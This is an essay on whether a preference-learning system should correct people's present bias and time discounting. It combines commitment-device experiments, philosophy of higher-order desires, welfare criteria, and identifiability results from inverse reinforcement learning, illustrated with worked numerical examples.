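People can easily say they disown their impatience, so economists have looked for people who show it by what they do. Someone who expects to be tempted and doesn't want to give in may accept a restriction on their future choices even if they get nothing in return.

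Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They asked 1,777 current and former clients to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and a larger sum in seven. About 27.5 per cent were more patient in the second choice, as hyperbolic discounters are, while 19.8 per cent were less patient. The bank then offered 710 of the clients an account that locked their money away until a date or a total they chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, and 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one.

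Women whose answers fitted hyperbolic discounting were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account than other women, though this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. For men the difference was 4.6 points and could easily be chance. After a year, the average balance of everyone offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group's. This extra rise was 81 per cent of their starting balance, and was also significant only at the 10 per cent level. So a sizeable minority wanted to lock up their savings, and some of them probably wanted to because they disapproved of their own impatience. Declining the account doesn't show that the other 72 per cent approved of theirs, since they might have been patient already, unaware of the problem, or worried about needing the money.

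A later experiment gives reasons to distrust even the choices of people who sign up for commitment contracts. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, yet 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16.

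The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than that number of times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. Nobody can coherently want to stop themselves both from going and from not going, so some of these choices must reflect confusion about the offer or a wish to please the experimenters. Attention checks suggest few people were careless.

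The same experiment contains a better measure of endorsement. Someone who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that, they presumably value the payment's effect on their behaviour. With a payment of $1 a visit, members expected to go 12.92 times on average but valued the scheme at $18.30, $5.38 more than they expected to earn. Across all the payment levels, they valued each additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, with the lower figure allowing for social pressure. On average, then, these members wanted to exercise more.

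This measure roughly tripled when the researchers told some members how often they had been going and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their attendance. But the share who chose contracts for more visits fell by 8 percentage points. People who know their resolve is weak may want to change more than anyone and still refuse a contract they expect to break. The contracts were a bad deal for many who took them, and 35 per cent of takers missed their targets. In another Philippine experiment, with 913 people, Anett John found that 55 per cent of clients defaulted on savings plans whose instalments and penalties they had chosen themselves.

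People may also commit themselves for reasons unrelated to disapproval of their own impatience. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could bind themselves to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. A model in which they were trying to maximise their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they feared that their willpower would fail. A learner designed to infer what people endorse should therefore probably treat signing up for a commitment device as weak evidence that somebody disowns their impatience, and declining one as even weaker evidence that they endorse it. Economists have further reasons to doubt that commitment data can identify time inconsistency.

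In *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*, Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021) asked 488 Americans to imagine being halfway through a ten-year space voyage. Some were told that the ship would serve their favourite meal on a single day. They rated how strongly they would prefer that day to be tomorrow or a year away, and answered a similar question about yesterday and a year ago. Others answered about their most disliked meal, a community award or the release of embarrassing photographs. The average answers showed similar patterns for past and future, but individuals varied widely, and a large proportion showed no near-bias. A person's answers about the future did not predict their answers about the past.

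This variety is a problem for any learner that makes the same assumption about everyone. But the astronauts said only what they would prefer. They didn't say whether they approved of that preference, so a participant who wanted the meal tomorrow could be like either Joel or Ines.

### The judge is also impatient

It is unclear why a wish about one's desires should have more authority than the desires themselves. It is one more thing the person wants, and they could have a further wish about that one, and so on without end. Frankfurt at first replied that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to one desire. The philosopher Gary Watson, quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, called this "arbitrary", since refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the last wish counts as what the person really wants. Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of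 decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

He then compared the person to someone checking a sum. You can always check again, but it is reasonable to stop when you are confident that another check would give the same answer. A preference learner could likewise stop asking when further reflection no longer changes the smoker's verdict. This deals with the endless series well enough in practice, and few people have opinions beyond the third level anyway. But Watson's question about authority remains, because the craving may be just as stable as the verdict, and an attitude can be stable without being more truly one's own.

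Ines's disapproval of her impatience also has causes, so if she ought to hear about the crows, she ought to hear how parents, churches and banks taught her to admire thrift. She might decide that her guilt about the weekend came from a grandmother who had lived through a famine, and that it suits her life no better than her impatience does. A fair test would give her both histories before asking what she endorses, because hearing only about the crows would tilt the result towards correction.

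The more serious problem is that people always reflect at a particular moment, with the appetites and discount function they have then. Frankfurt (2005) describes how we can detach ourselves from what is going on in our minds and observe it "from a distance". But a hyperbolic discounter who plans a month ahead has distance only from the rewards in question. They weigh day 30 and day 31 almost equally, much as a temporally neutral judge would, yet at that same moment they would still take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

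Planning ahead also makes effort look small. A person buying a gym membership counts 16 units of future effort as 8. It is easy to disapprove of turning back at the gym door when the exercise will fall to your future self. Pleasures also look smaller in advance. A person who has just eaten a large lunch can easily plan a week without puddings, partly because they can't feel at that moment what they would be giving up. A system that always consults people when they are calmly planning therefore favours the preferences they have then over the ones they have when the pudding is in front of them. Carrera and colleagues judge their contracts by people's long-run preferences, and acknowledge that this standard, though common, is controversial.

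We could let the person choose which of their judgements over time should count, as Yudkowsky's condition about how we wish to be extrapolated seems to allow. But their choice may depend on when we ask. They may favour whatever judgement they hold at the time, whether at breakfast or at midnight while drinking with friends.

A better approach is to ask the person at several times, including during the temptation and after it. The smoker dislikes the craving in the morning, while lighting up and the next day, so the answer is the same whenever we ask. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is persuasive because he too objects to the drug even as he takes it. The bank clients in the Philippines may have been similarly consistent. When 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had matured, the owners of all but one renewed the lock instead of withdrawing the money. However, half of all the accounts in the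 experiment held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2, so many of these clients may have had little to withdraw.

The walker may not give such a steady answer. They are determined to avoid the donut at the start, delighted to have one beside the shop, and may not care by the evening. Their considered judgement then divides in the same way as their preferences, so the system cannot use it to break the tie. Even the smoker, who disapproves at every moment, has said only that they want to be less impatient, but B requires a number.

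## How much discounting a correction should remove

Even if a system has good reason to correct the smoker's impatience, it still has to decide how much to correct. Economists usually remove only the extra weight on the present, whereas the program by Evans and colleagues ignores all discounting when it reports what someone prefers. These two corrections can produce different advice for the same person.

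### One person and three rewards

Suppose someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 per year must choose between 10 units of enjoyment now, 12 in a year and 18 in ten years, all of them certain.

| | 10 now | 12 in a year | 18 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the person is | 10 | 7.98 | 7.54 |
| Without present bias (β = 1) | 10 | 11.4 | 10.78 |
| Without any discounting | 10 | 12 | 18 |

With no correction, the person takes the 10. Without present bias, they would wait a year for the 12, and without any discounting, they would wait ten years for the 18. An instruction to "remove the impatience" could therefore mean recommending either the 12 or the 18.

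Over short delays, the two corrections hardly differ. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out that a man who cares 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow would, if he discounted exponentially, care roughly 40 times more about today than about the same day next year. They think nobody is like that. Any noticeable impatience over a day must therefore be mostly present bias, so either correction would give the same advice to a walker beside a donut shop. Over decades, δ matters a great deal. Even after a system removes their present bias, a 20-year-old smoker with a δ of 0.95 a year gives their breathing at 60 about 13 per cent of its full weight.

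### The long-run criterion

The usual correction in economics treats β as the mistake and keeps δ. It comes from *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), where O'Donoghue and Rabin call it the "long-run perspective". They add a fictitious period 0, before any of the rewards, when the person has nothing to decide and no immediate pleasure to pursue. Whatever the person would want at that point counts as best for them.

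In that paper, the person in period 0 weighs all later periods equally only because O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ to 1 throughout to keep the model simple. They explain in their 2015 paper that the criterion amounts to setting β to 1, so a person with a δ of 0.95 keeps that δ and is not temporally neutral. By this criterion, the person in the example should choose the 12.

*Optimal taxes for sin goods* (2005) treats present bias (β) as an error because it is a preference for immediate gratification that people "disagree with at every other moment of their lives". Suppose someone decides each week whether to buy potato chips, and the price and later harm to health add up to 10. Thinking ahead, they want to buy chips only in weeks when their enjoyment would exceed 10. In the shop, with β at 0.7, they buy whenever it would exceed 7. The correction therefore changes their decision only in weeks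 when the enjoyment is between 7 and 10, and they still buy chips in weeks when they would enjoy them more than that.

They also think the main alternative, the Pareto criterion, is too demanding. It treats the person at each moment as a separate self, and counts one option as better only if some self prefers it and none prefers the other. A single self can therefore block a ranking that almost all the others support. In practice, the Pareto criterion often agrees with the long-run criterion, which O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture economists will eventually settle on. Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, shows that any outcome that is efficient by the Pareto criterion is also efficient by the long-run one. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, reports a similar result for beta-delta consumers who spread a budget over a lifetime. The plans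 that pass a weak version of the Pareto criterion are those the person prefers at the first moment, and if that moment is short, they are approximately the plans that are best by the long-run criterion.

Ericson and Laibson give another common justification, that the preferences left after removing β are the ones that persist. But they list the choice of criterion among the field's open questions.

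The person's preferences at other moments are strong evidence against taking the 10, but weaker evidence for the 12. A year before the choice, the person values the three rewards at 6.65, 7.58 and 7.17, so they would pick the 12. The order is the same at every earlier date. But from the second year after the choice, only the 18 could still lie ahead. The person will then wish they had chosen the 18 if they no longer care about past pleasures, but may be glad of the 12 if they do. Bernheim points out that choices can't reveal how people feel about past consumption, since nobody gets to choose their past. So we can't assume that the later moments support removing only β.

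### Bernheim's objections

Bernheim objects that the beta-delta formula describes what people choose but doesn't show which part is a mistake. He lists several accounts that fit the same choices. In one, people suffer from "future bias". Their true yearly discount factor is β times δ, or 0.665, but irrational anxiety about the distant future makes them give it too much weight. On this account, the true values of the three rewards are 10, 7.98 and 0.30, so the person is right to take the 10, and their only mistake is to value the 18 at 7.54 instead of 0.30.

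In another account, each choice is a bargain between a patient planner, who discounts at 0.95 a year, and a doer, who cares only about the present. The planner values the rewards at 10, 11.4 and 10.78, while the doer values them at 10, 0 and 0. If the planner has 70 per cent of the bargaining power, the combined values are again 10, 7.98 and 7.54. In this account, setting β to 1 means ignoring the doer. As Bernheim notes, the planner and the doer could equally be a married couple, and few people would call the less patient spouse's preferences a bias.

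Brain scans probably wouldn't settle the matter either. Immediate and delayed payoffs activate different regions, but activity in the region for delayed payoffs could come from planning or from the anxiety that causes future bias. Bernheim concludes that favoring one of these objectives over another is an arbitrary judgement from outside.

The future-bias account is less convincing than the others. Bernheim himself says in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) that we should be suspicious of a supposed true preference that no setting would bring out. The person acts on their long-run preferences whenever they choose a year or more ahead, but they never make a choice that values the 18 at 0.30. We get that figure only by chaining together ten separate choices, each between an immediate reward and one a year later.

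His later paper also proposes a test for mistakes. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road. Someone who pulls a visitor back isn't overruling the visitor's preferences, because the visitor thought it was safe to cross. The person who takes the 10 has misunderstood nothing, so by this test they have made no mistake. They would have made one if they had turned down a long-term investment because they didn't understand compound interest.

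The smoker may fail the test too. Bernheim cites research showing that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it exaggerates the connection. A smoker who sees a lighter may therefore expect more from the cigarette than it will give. This would justify correcting choices made around such cues, but it wouldn't show that present bias in general is a mistake.

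Bernheim also rejects regret as evidence of a mistake, because relying on it arbitrarily favours the later viewpoint over the earlier one. He doesn't think we can settle a conflict between two ways of presenting a choice by asking the person which they prefer, either. This only adds a third choice, and the one that disagrees with the other two may still be sound. The same objection applies to counting the moments at which people disagree with their own impatience. A defender of the long-run criterion could reply that the moment of impatience differs from the others only in what is near, and that nearness is a bad reason to prefer anything. This is a good reply, but it also counts against δ, which gives more weight to nearer rewards too.

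### Holding someone to an earlier plan

A system could instead treat everyone as resolute. It would leave their discounting unchanged, pick a date and hold them to the plan they favoured then. The beta-delta discounter favours the 12 on any date before the choice, so this has the same result as removing β.

For a true hyperbolic discounter, the outcome can depend on how far ahead the person is choosing, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by picking the right date. With k = 1 and delays in years, the person prefers the 10 when choosing less than four years ahead, the 12 between four and 16 years ahead, and the 18 beyond that.

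What a person preferred at the earliest possible date has no special authority. Callender's orange car example illustrates that people needn't honour what they wanted ten years ago. If the system uses a date when all the rewards are still far off, nothing is tempting yet, but five years and 20 years are both far off and give different answers. The system could also use the person's preferences when it was first installed. Bernheim considers a similar proposal for policymakers and finds it peculiar, because the timing of a planner's decision shouldn't affect how well off somebody is.

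The best candidate is a date the person has chosen through their own actions. If a gym member buys a year's membership to bind themselves, a system that holds them to it is carrying out their decision. This justification covers only people who meant to bind themselves, which excludes naive members, who expected to go willingly and never asked anyone to make them.

### Which argument supports which correction

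An appeal to inconsistency can justify only the removal of β. Once β is 1, the person discounts exponentially, so their preferences stay consistent over time whether δ is 0.95 or even 0.5.

Even for β, inconsistency alone doesn't show that a correction should make the person more patient. A constant yearly factor of 0.665 would make them just as consistent as one of 0.95, and they would take the 10. A defender of the more patient correction needs another reason, such as the persistence of the long-run preferences.

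According to the evolutionary debunking argument, the origins of near-bias show that nearness deserves no weight of its own. If so, they count against a steady preference for sooner pleasures as much as against a sudden craving. To the extent that δ reflects near-bias, the argument supports removing that discounting too, and the person should wait for the 18.

Neither argument counts against discounting for real risk, because such discounting depends on a belief about what will happen. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a promised reward falls through. All of the discounting in δ is then an accurate allowance for risk. After removing all near-bias, the system should value the rewards at 10, 11.4 and 10.78, and recommend the 12. If the risk is only 2 per cent a year, the values are 10, 11.76 and 14.71, and the 18 is best. The recommendation changes at a risk of about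 4.4 per cent a year, so even a system that rejects near-bias completely needs a good estimate of the risk to give advice.

Some of the discounting attributed to β could also reflect risk. Ericson and Laibson include the risk that the other party won't pay among the causes of present-focused choices. If 30 per cent of promises to pay later are broken, however long the delay, a promise of 12 is worth at most 8.4, and the person is right to prefer 10 now. A system that set β to 1 would then wrongly advise waiting. If the person has overestimated the risk, the system should correct the estimate with evidence about who pays, without changing the preference.

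### Can a defender of correction stop at β?

Many people who want to correct impatience would remove only present bias (β) and leave long-run discounting (δ) alone. It seems reasonable to help someone keep their resolutions, but presumptuous to make them wait ten years for a reward they have never wanted to wait for. However, anyone who uses the debunking argument to justify correcting β needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to δ.

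Evolution can explain exponential discounting as well as the pull of the present, because a blackbird that faces a known, constant risk from crows does best to discount exponentially. If an evolutionary origin discredits present bias (β), it should also discredit exponential discounting (δ) that has the same origin.

The defender might say that δ has a different basis, such as the weakening of psychological connections over time that Parfit describes. That fits a discount of 5 per cent a year much better than it fits the walker's steep discounting. If that is why the person discounts, δ isn't a response to nearness as such. But the defender would have to show that this is the person's reason, and Brink would still deny that it is a good reason.

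A more promising defence is that a system should normally respect a person's preferences wherever they came from, and should look at their origins only when the preferences conflict. The person in the example prefers the 10 today but preferred the 12 a year ago. Since the preference for the 10 depends more on how near the reward is, the system should follow the preference for the 12. The person has never preferred the 18 at any time up to the choice, so there is no conflict for the system to resolve in favour of the 18. This position is coherent, and it explains why the correction should make people more patient. But it reduces the debunking argument to a tie-breaker. The defender has to give up the premise that a preference counts only if the person would keep it after learning its origins, and can no longer object when a steady discounter neglects their old age.

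The tie-breaker also removes β and leaves δ only if the two are really separate. A hyperbolic discounter who looks more than 16 years ahead prefers the 18, so their preferences conflict again, and the same rule favours the 18. In principle, the rule would remove all discounting, though few people have firm preferences about rewards that far away.

It therefore matters which formula fits people better. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that researchers have rarely compared the two directly, but they think beta-delta captures the psychology better. In some experiments where both payments are delayed, people discount almost exponentially, as beta-delta predicts. In one study that Ericson and Laibson describe, thirsty people strongly preferred a drink now to a larger one in five minutes, but were much more patient when choosing between a drink in 20 minutes and a larger one in 25.

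Other results suggest that the extra weight people give the present fades more gradually. Ericson and Laibson also describe a study of unpleasant tasks by Augenblick, who found discount factors of 0.94 for a delay of a few hours, 0.91 for a day and 0.87 for a week. If a system counted only the first few hours as the present and attributed the rest of the week's decline to δ, that weekly rate, compounded over a year, would imply that the person gives next year less than 2 per cent of the weight they give later today. Hardly anyone is that impatient about next year, so a correction for present bias would have to cover at least the whole week.

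## Whether behaviour reveals what a person would choose without impatience

To correct someone's impatience, a system needs the value that person places on each outcome before discounting. In the three-reward example, these values were given as 10, 12 and 18. A real system would have to infer them from choices the person made while impatient, which can be impossible even with unlimited data.

### Planners and rewards

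Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner, p, is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a choice for every situation the person could face. A rational planner returns the best policy for R, while a hyperbolic discounter's planner returns whatever policy the discounting leads to. All of the person's biases belong to p. A pair fits a person whose policy is π if

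p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so further observation can't help. The observer still can't work out the reward function R, because any R fits any π if the planner ignores R and returns π anyway. The walker who goes into the donut shop might want a donut, a vegetarian lunch or no lunch at all, depending on how bad they are at getting what they want.

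This ignorance can lead to large losses. Everitt and colleagues proved that any policy a system follows will, under some reward function, lose at least half as much as the largest loss possible for any policy. Suppose there are two lunches, each worth between −1 and 1. Choosing a lunch worth −1 over one worth 1 loses 2, the largest possible loss. A system that flips a coin between those two lunches still loses 1 on average.

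Nobody would take a planner that ignores its reward seriously, so it seems natural to look for the simplest pair that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. For the walker standing next to the donut shop, who goes in, the pairs are:

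| Planner | Reward for going in | Reward for walking on | What a rational planner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Go in |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Walk on |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Either |

The fully rational walker gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each situation and 0 for anything else. The anti-rational walker always does what they least want. The indifferent walker wants nothing and happens to act this way.

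These pairs are so simple because each is only slightly longer than a sensible explanation of the walker. Any such explanation fits the walker's behaviour, so its program must be able to produce the walker's policy. Adding a few lines that run the program and assign a reward of 1 to each choice in the policy gives the fully rational pair. Similar additions produce the other two pairs.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. If a planner p with reward function R fits the behaviour, so does −p with −R, because −p treats every reward function as its negative and therefore acts on −R as p acts on R.

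Suppose the walker really is a naive discounter with k = 1 who values the cafe at 14 and the donut at 6 before discounting. Correcting the discounting sends them to the cafe. The fully rational pair has no impatience to correct, because under it the walker wanted to set out for the cafe and then wanted to go into the donut shop. Advice based on the anti-rational pair would be to walk past the shop, which looks sensible, but at the start of the walk it would have been not to set out for the cafe. In the opposite of the true pair, the cafe is worth −14 and the donut −6, so the walker prefers the donut but has a planner that picks the worst option after discounting.

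The same method works for people whose choices are partly random. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit such behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For the smoker who smokes on 99 evenings out of 100, the rewards are about −0.01 for smoking and −4.6 for abstaining. Tonight's choice then has no effect on the value of future evenings, so this reward function fits equally well with any discount factor.

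### How much simplicity can settle

Under the usual simplicity prior, a few extra lines of code can make a pair much less likely, because each extra bit of program halves its probability. A pair that is 30 bits longer starts out about a billion times less likely. If people were hyperbolic discounters with a fixed k and a handful of utilities, the prior might strongly favour that description over the fully rational pair.

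Mindermann and Armstrong therefore also need to show that any reasonable account of a real person is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is. One of their arguments uses an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of somebody's biases would have to include many such differences. Impatience similarly varies between effort and money. The conjecture is plausible for real people but unproven.

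However, even when a person's choices fit a discounting model exactly, simplicity doesn't settle whether impatience is part of their utilities. A program that applies the discount outside the utilities, as with U, is about as long as one that applies it inside, as with W. Adding two minus signs to either program hardly makes it longer.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the longer version, shows in an appendix that the result still holds if the measure also counts a program's running time. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, fails because each absurd pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but other absurd pairs could divide the complexity evenly.

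Another appendix suggests examining how the person makes decisions. In its example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both motives lead her to call, but one makes winning rewarding and the other makes losing rewarding. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to find in a brain than in a labelled computer program. For the walker, we would have to find one process that values the cafe at 14 and another that discounts it. Infante and colleagues said economists lacked this kind of evidence.

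People nevertheless judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Treating the walker's discounting as part of the planner is one such assumption. Asking the walker to decide doesn't fully avoid the difficulty, because even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

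### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues faced this problem in 2019 when they trained a neural network to learn how people plan. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, but they also had to assume either that the person plans near-optimally or that the rewards in some tasks are known. The second assumption was needed because someone with the opposite reward function and the opposite planner would behave just as that person does in every task.

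Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The system inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour, then used them to plan a route. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the reward its route earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average over all simulated people | Naive discounters with random error |
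|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Assume only random error | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4 | 75.8 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 98.5 |
| Learn the planner with neither further assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For naive discounters who also made random errors, learning the planner did much better than the standard assumption of random error when the researcher supplied the true rewards in some tasks. Without those rewards, the method in the table did slightly worse than that assumption. A version that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn, instead of together, did somewhat better, at 82.5. Researchers can easily supply true rewards in a simulation, but with real people they would already have to know what some impatient people value apart from their impatience, which is what the system was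 supposed to find out.

The method with neither further assumption earned almost nothing, but it predicted behaviour best. In new grids it predicted 71 per cent of the moves of naive discounters who made no random errors, against 62 per cent for the method that started from near-optimal planning. A designer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore have chosen one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless.

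Replacing exact planning with a neural network also lowered the score for a person who planned perfectly, from 98 per cent to about 87 per cent. Better networks could reduce this drop but wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions.

### When the observer knows the discount function

Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows much more, and is missing only the person's reward function. The observer knows the person's discount function d, whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute, and how reliably they pick the better option. The observer also knows the exact probability that the person takes each action in each situation.

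All three of their models keep the rule that an action's probability is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is its value. They differ in how the person calculates Q. For a naive person,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + max V₁(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and V₁ is the value of a plan from there onwards, with weights d(1), d(2) and so on. The maximum is over all plans. A sophisticated person replaces this maximum with the value of what they will actually do later. Their forecast can depend on how they will later choose between equally good options, so Skalse and Abate assume they will pick each equally often. A resolute person keeps using the weights from the start.

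Behaviour can't fully determine R under these models, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q values in a state. With α = 1, a person chooses an action worth 3 over one worth 2 about 73 per cent of the time, and does exactly the same if the values are 103 and 102. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour whenever

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) can be any number for each state, as long as it is the same for every action there. This is called potential shaping. Under exponential discounting, the second reward function has a simple formula, which Rawat and Rust give in this form:

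R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

The function h can assign any number to each state. In effect, the person gains a bonus when they enter a state and loses it when they leave, with an adjustment for the delay, so the bonus doesn't affect what they do.

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people determines their reward function only up to potential shaping, whatever their discount function. They leave open exactly how ambiguous the reward function is for resolute people. A resolute person's Q values depend on how much time has passed, but the reward function can't, so the same method of proof doesn't work.

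This ambiguity is harmless if the system only wants to predict the person in the same circumstances. But a correction uses the inferred rewards with a different discount function. Let d₁ be the person's discount function and d₂ the one used for the correction, and let f and g be any two of the three models, or the same one twice. The letter τ stands for the circumstances, meaning which actions lead to which states. Theorem 8 states that unless d₁ and d₂ agree at every delay that could arise, there are circumstances τ in which every reward function R₁ has a rival R₂ such that

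f(R₁; τ, d₁) = f(R₂; τ, d₁), but g(R₁; τ, d₂) ≠ g(R₂; τ, d₂)

The person would behave identically with either reward function, but the corrected behaviour would differ. The proof uses a fork where the person can leave at once or stay on a path. It adds x to the reward for leaving and x/d₁(t) to a reward t steps along the path. For someone who discounts by d₁, both options improve by x, so the choice stays the same. Under d₂, the path improves by x·d₂(t)/d₁(t) instead of x, so the comparison changes.

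Theorem 8 guarantees only that such circumstances exist, and they might be rare. Theorem 9 covers nearly all circumstances. They must end after a limited number of steps, and the person's choices must affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. In any such circumstances, every R₁ has a rival R₂ with the same property as before, provided that

d₁(1)/d₁(0) ≠ d₂(1)/d₂(0)

If the first of these ratios also differs from γ, some R₂ produces the same behaviour as R₁ but has a different best plan under exponential discounting with factor γ.

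Removing all discounting means setting γ to 1. A hyperbolic discounter's first ratio is 1/(1 + k), which is less than 1 whenever k is above 0, so Theorem 9 applies to this correction for every hyperbolic discounter. Removing only present bias has the same problem, because it changes a beta-delta discounter's first ratio from βδ to δ, and these differ whenever β is below 1.

### A boat trip to an island

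Suppose that a person with k = 1 can stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a boat to an island. On the island they can walk or swim. The boat trip happens now and the island comes one step later, so the island gets a weight of 1/2. Two reward functions are possible:

| | Boat trip | Walk | Swim | Going, with discounting | Going, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
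| Reward B | 3 | −6 | −4 | 1 | −1 |

Under reward function A, the boat trip is dull but the island is pleasant. Under B, the boat trip is thrilling but the island is dreary, and swimming is merely less dreary than walking. With discounting, going is worth 1 under both (0 + 2/2 under A and 3 − 4/2 under B). On the island, swimming is worth 2 more than walking under both. If α is 1, a naive or sophisticated person takes the boat 73 per cent of the time and then swims 88 per cent of the time under either reward function.

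A system that removes the discounting should advise the person to go if A is true and to stay at home if B is true, but it could not learn which advice to give from any number of trips.

There are other possibilities besides these two. The boat trip could be worth any number x if walking is worth −2x and swimming is worth 2 − 2x. Going is then always worth 1 with discounting but 2 − x without it, so the correct advice changes when x is more than 2.

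The size of x matters because it shows how odd the rival reward function has to be. In general, the advice changes only when x is above 2/k. If k is 0.05, the boat trip would have to be worth more than 40 to somebody for whom swimming might be worth only 2. Theorem 9 applies to every k above 0, but for mild discounters a system can often dismiss rival reward functions as far-fetched. For steep discounters, who would benefit most from a correction, fairly ordinary reward functions can reverse it.

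Some advice doesn't depend on which reward function is true. Swimming is better than walking under A, under B and for every other x, with or without discounting. Rawat and Rust describe results showing that some predictions about new circumstances are similarly safe even when the data don't determine the rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) covers how to act on a reward function that the data only partly determine. In the boat example, a system that considers only A and B could compare the possible losses. The person loses 1 by going if B is true and 2 by staying at home if A is true, so going has the smaller worst-case loss. But this comparison also relies on an assumption, because if x has no limit, neither does the loss from going.

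### What else could reveal the rewards

The theorems allow the reward function to take any values. Economists often narrow the possibilities by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. If the observer assumes that walking on the island is worth 0, only A remains. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the behaviour perfectly and still lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances. The data from the boat trips would therefore not show the observer that the assumption was wrong.

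The program by Evans and colleagues also relies on a prior that limits each utility to a certain range. Suppose the donut is worth 10 on arrival and nothing afterwards, while the cafe is worth 63 on arrival and −55 one step later. A naive walker with k = 1 would set out for the cafe, by 2.64 to 2.50, and go into the donut shop when next to it, by 5.00 to 4.75. This is the same walk as before, but without discounting the donut is now better, by 10 to 8. Hardly anyone would have such strong and opposite reactions to a vegetarian lunch, so excluding these numbers is sensible. But the program's conclusion that the walker prefers the cafe depends partly on excluding them.

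This also explains why Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that biased people, when modelled correctly, often reveal more about their values than rational people do. In their randomly generated environments, a simulated person had one of only 64 possible reward functions, and the observer knew exactly how that person planned. Their driving test had four possible reward functions. A driver who looked only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Watching this driver supplied about half the information needed to identify the reward function. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged normally under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had.

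The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow infinitely many reward functions. Short-sighted behaviour can be very informative when an observer has a short list of candidate reward functions, but can still leave the corrected advice undetermined without such a list. Chan and colleagues also modelled hyperbolic discounting with a step-by-step formula in which the discount depends on the size of the future value. People who follow this formula don't change their minds as the walker does, so Chan and colleagues' finding may not fully apply to time-inconsistent people.

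Another remedy is to observe the person in different circumstances. If a friend offered to fly them to the island without the boat trip, they would usually accept under A and refuse under B. Making the crossing one step longer would also help. The island's weight would fall to 1/3, so going would be worth 0.67 under A and 1.67 under B, and the person would take the boat more often if B were true. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant, though Cao and colleagues assumed exponential discounting. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that if the observer doesn't know the planner, watching the person in more environments need not help, because the absurd pairs can fit those choices too.

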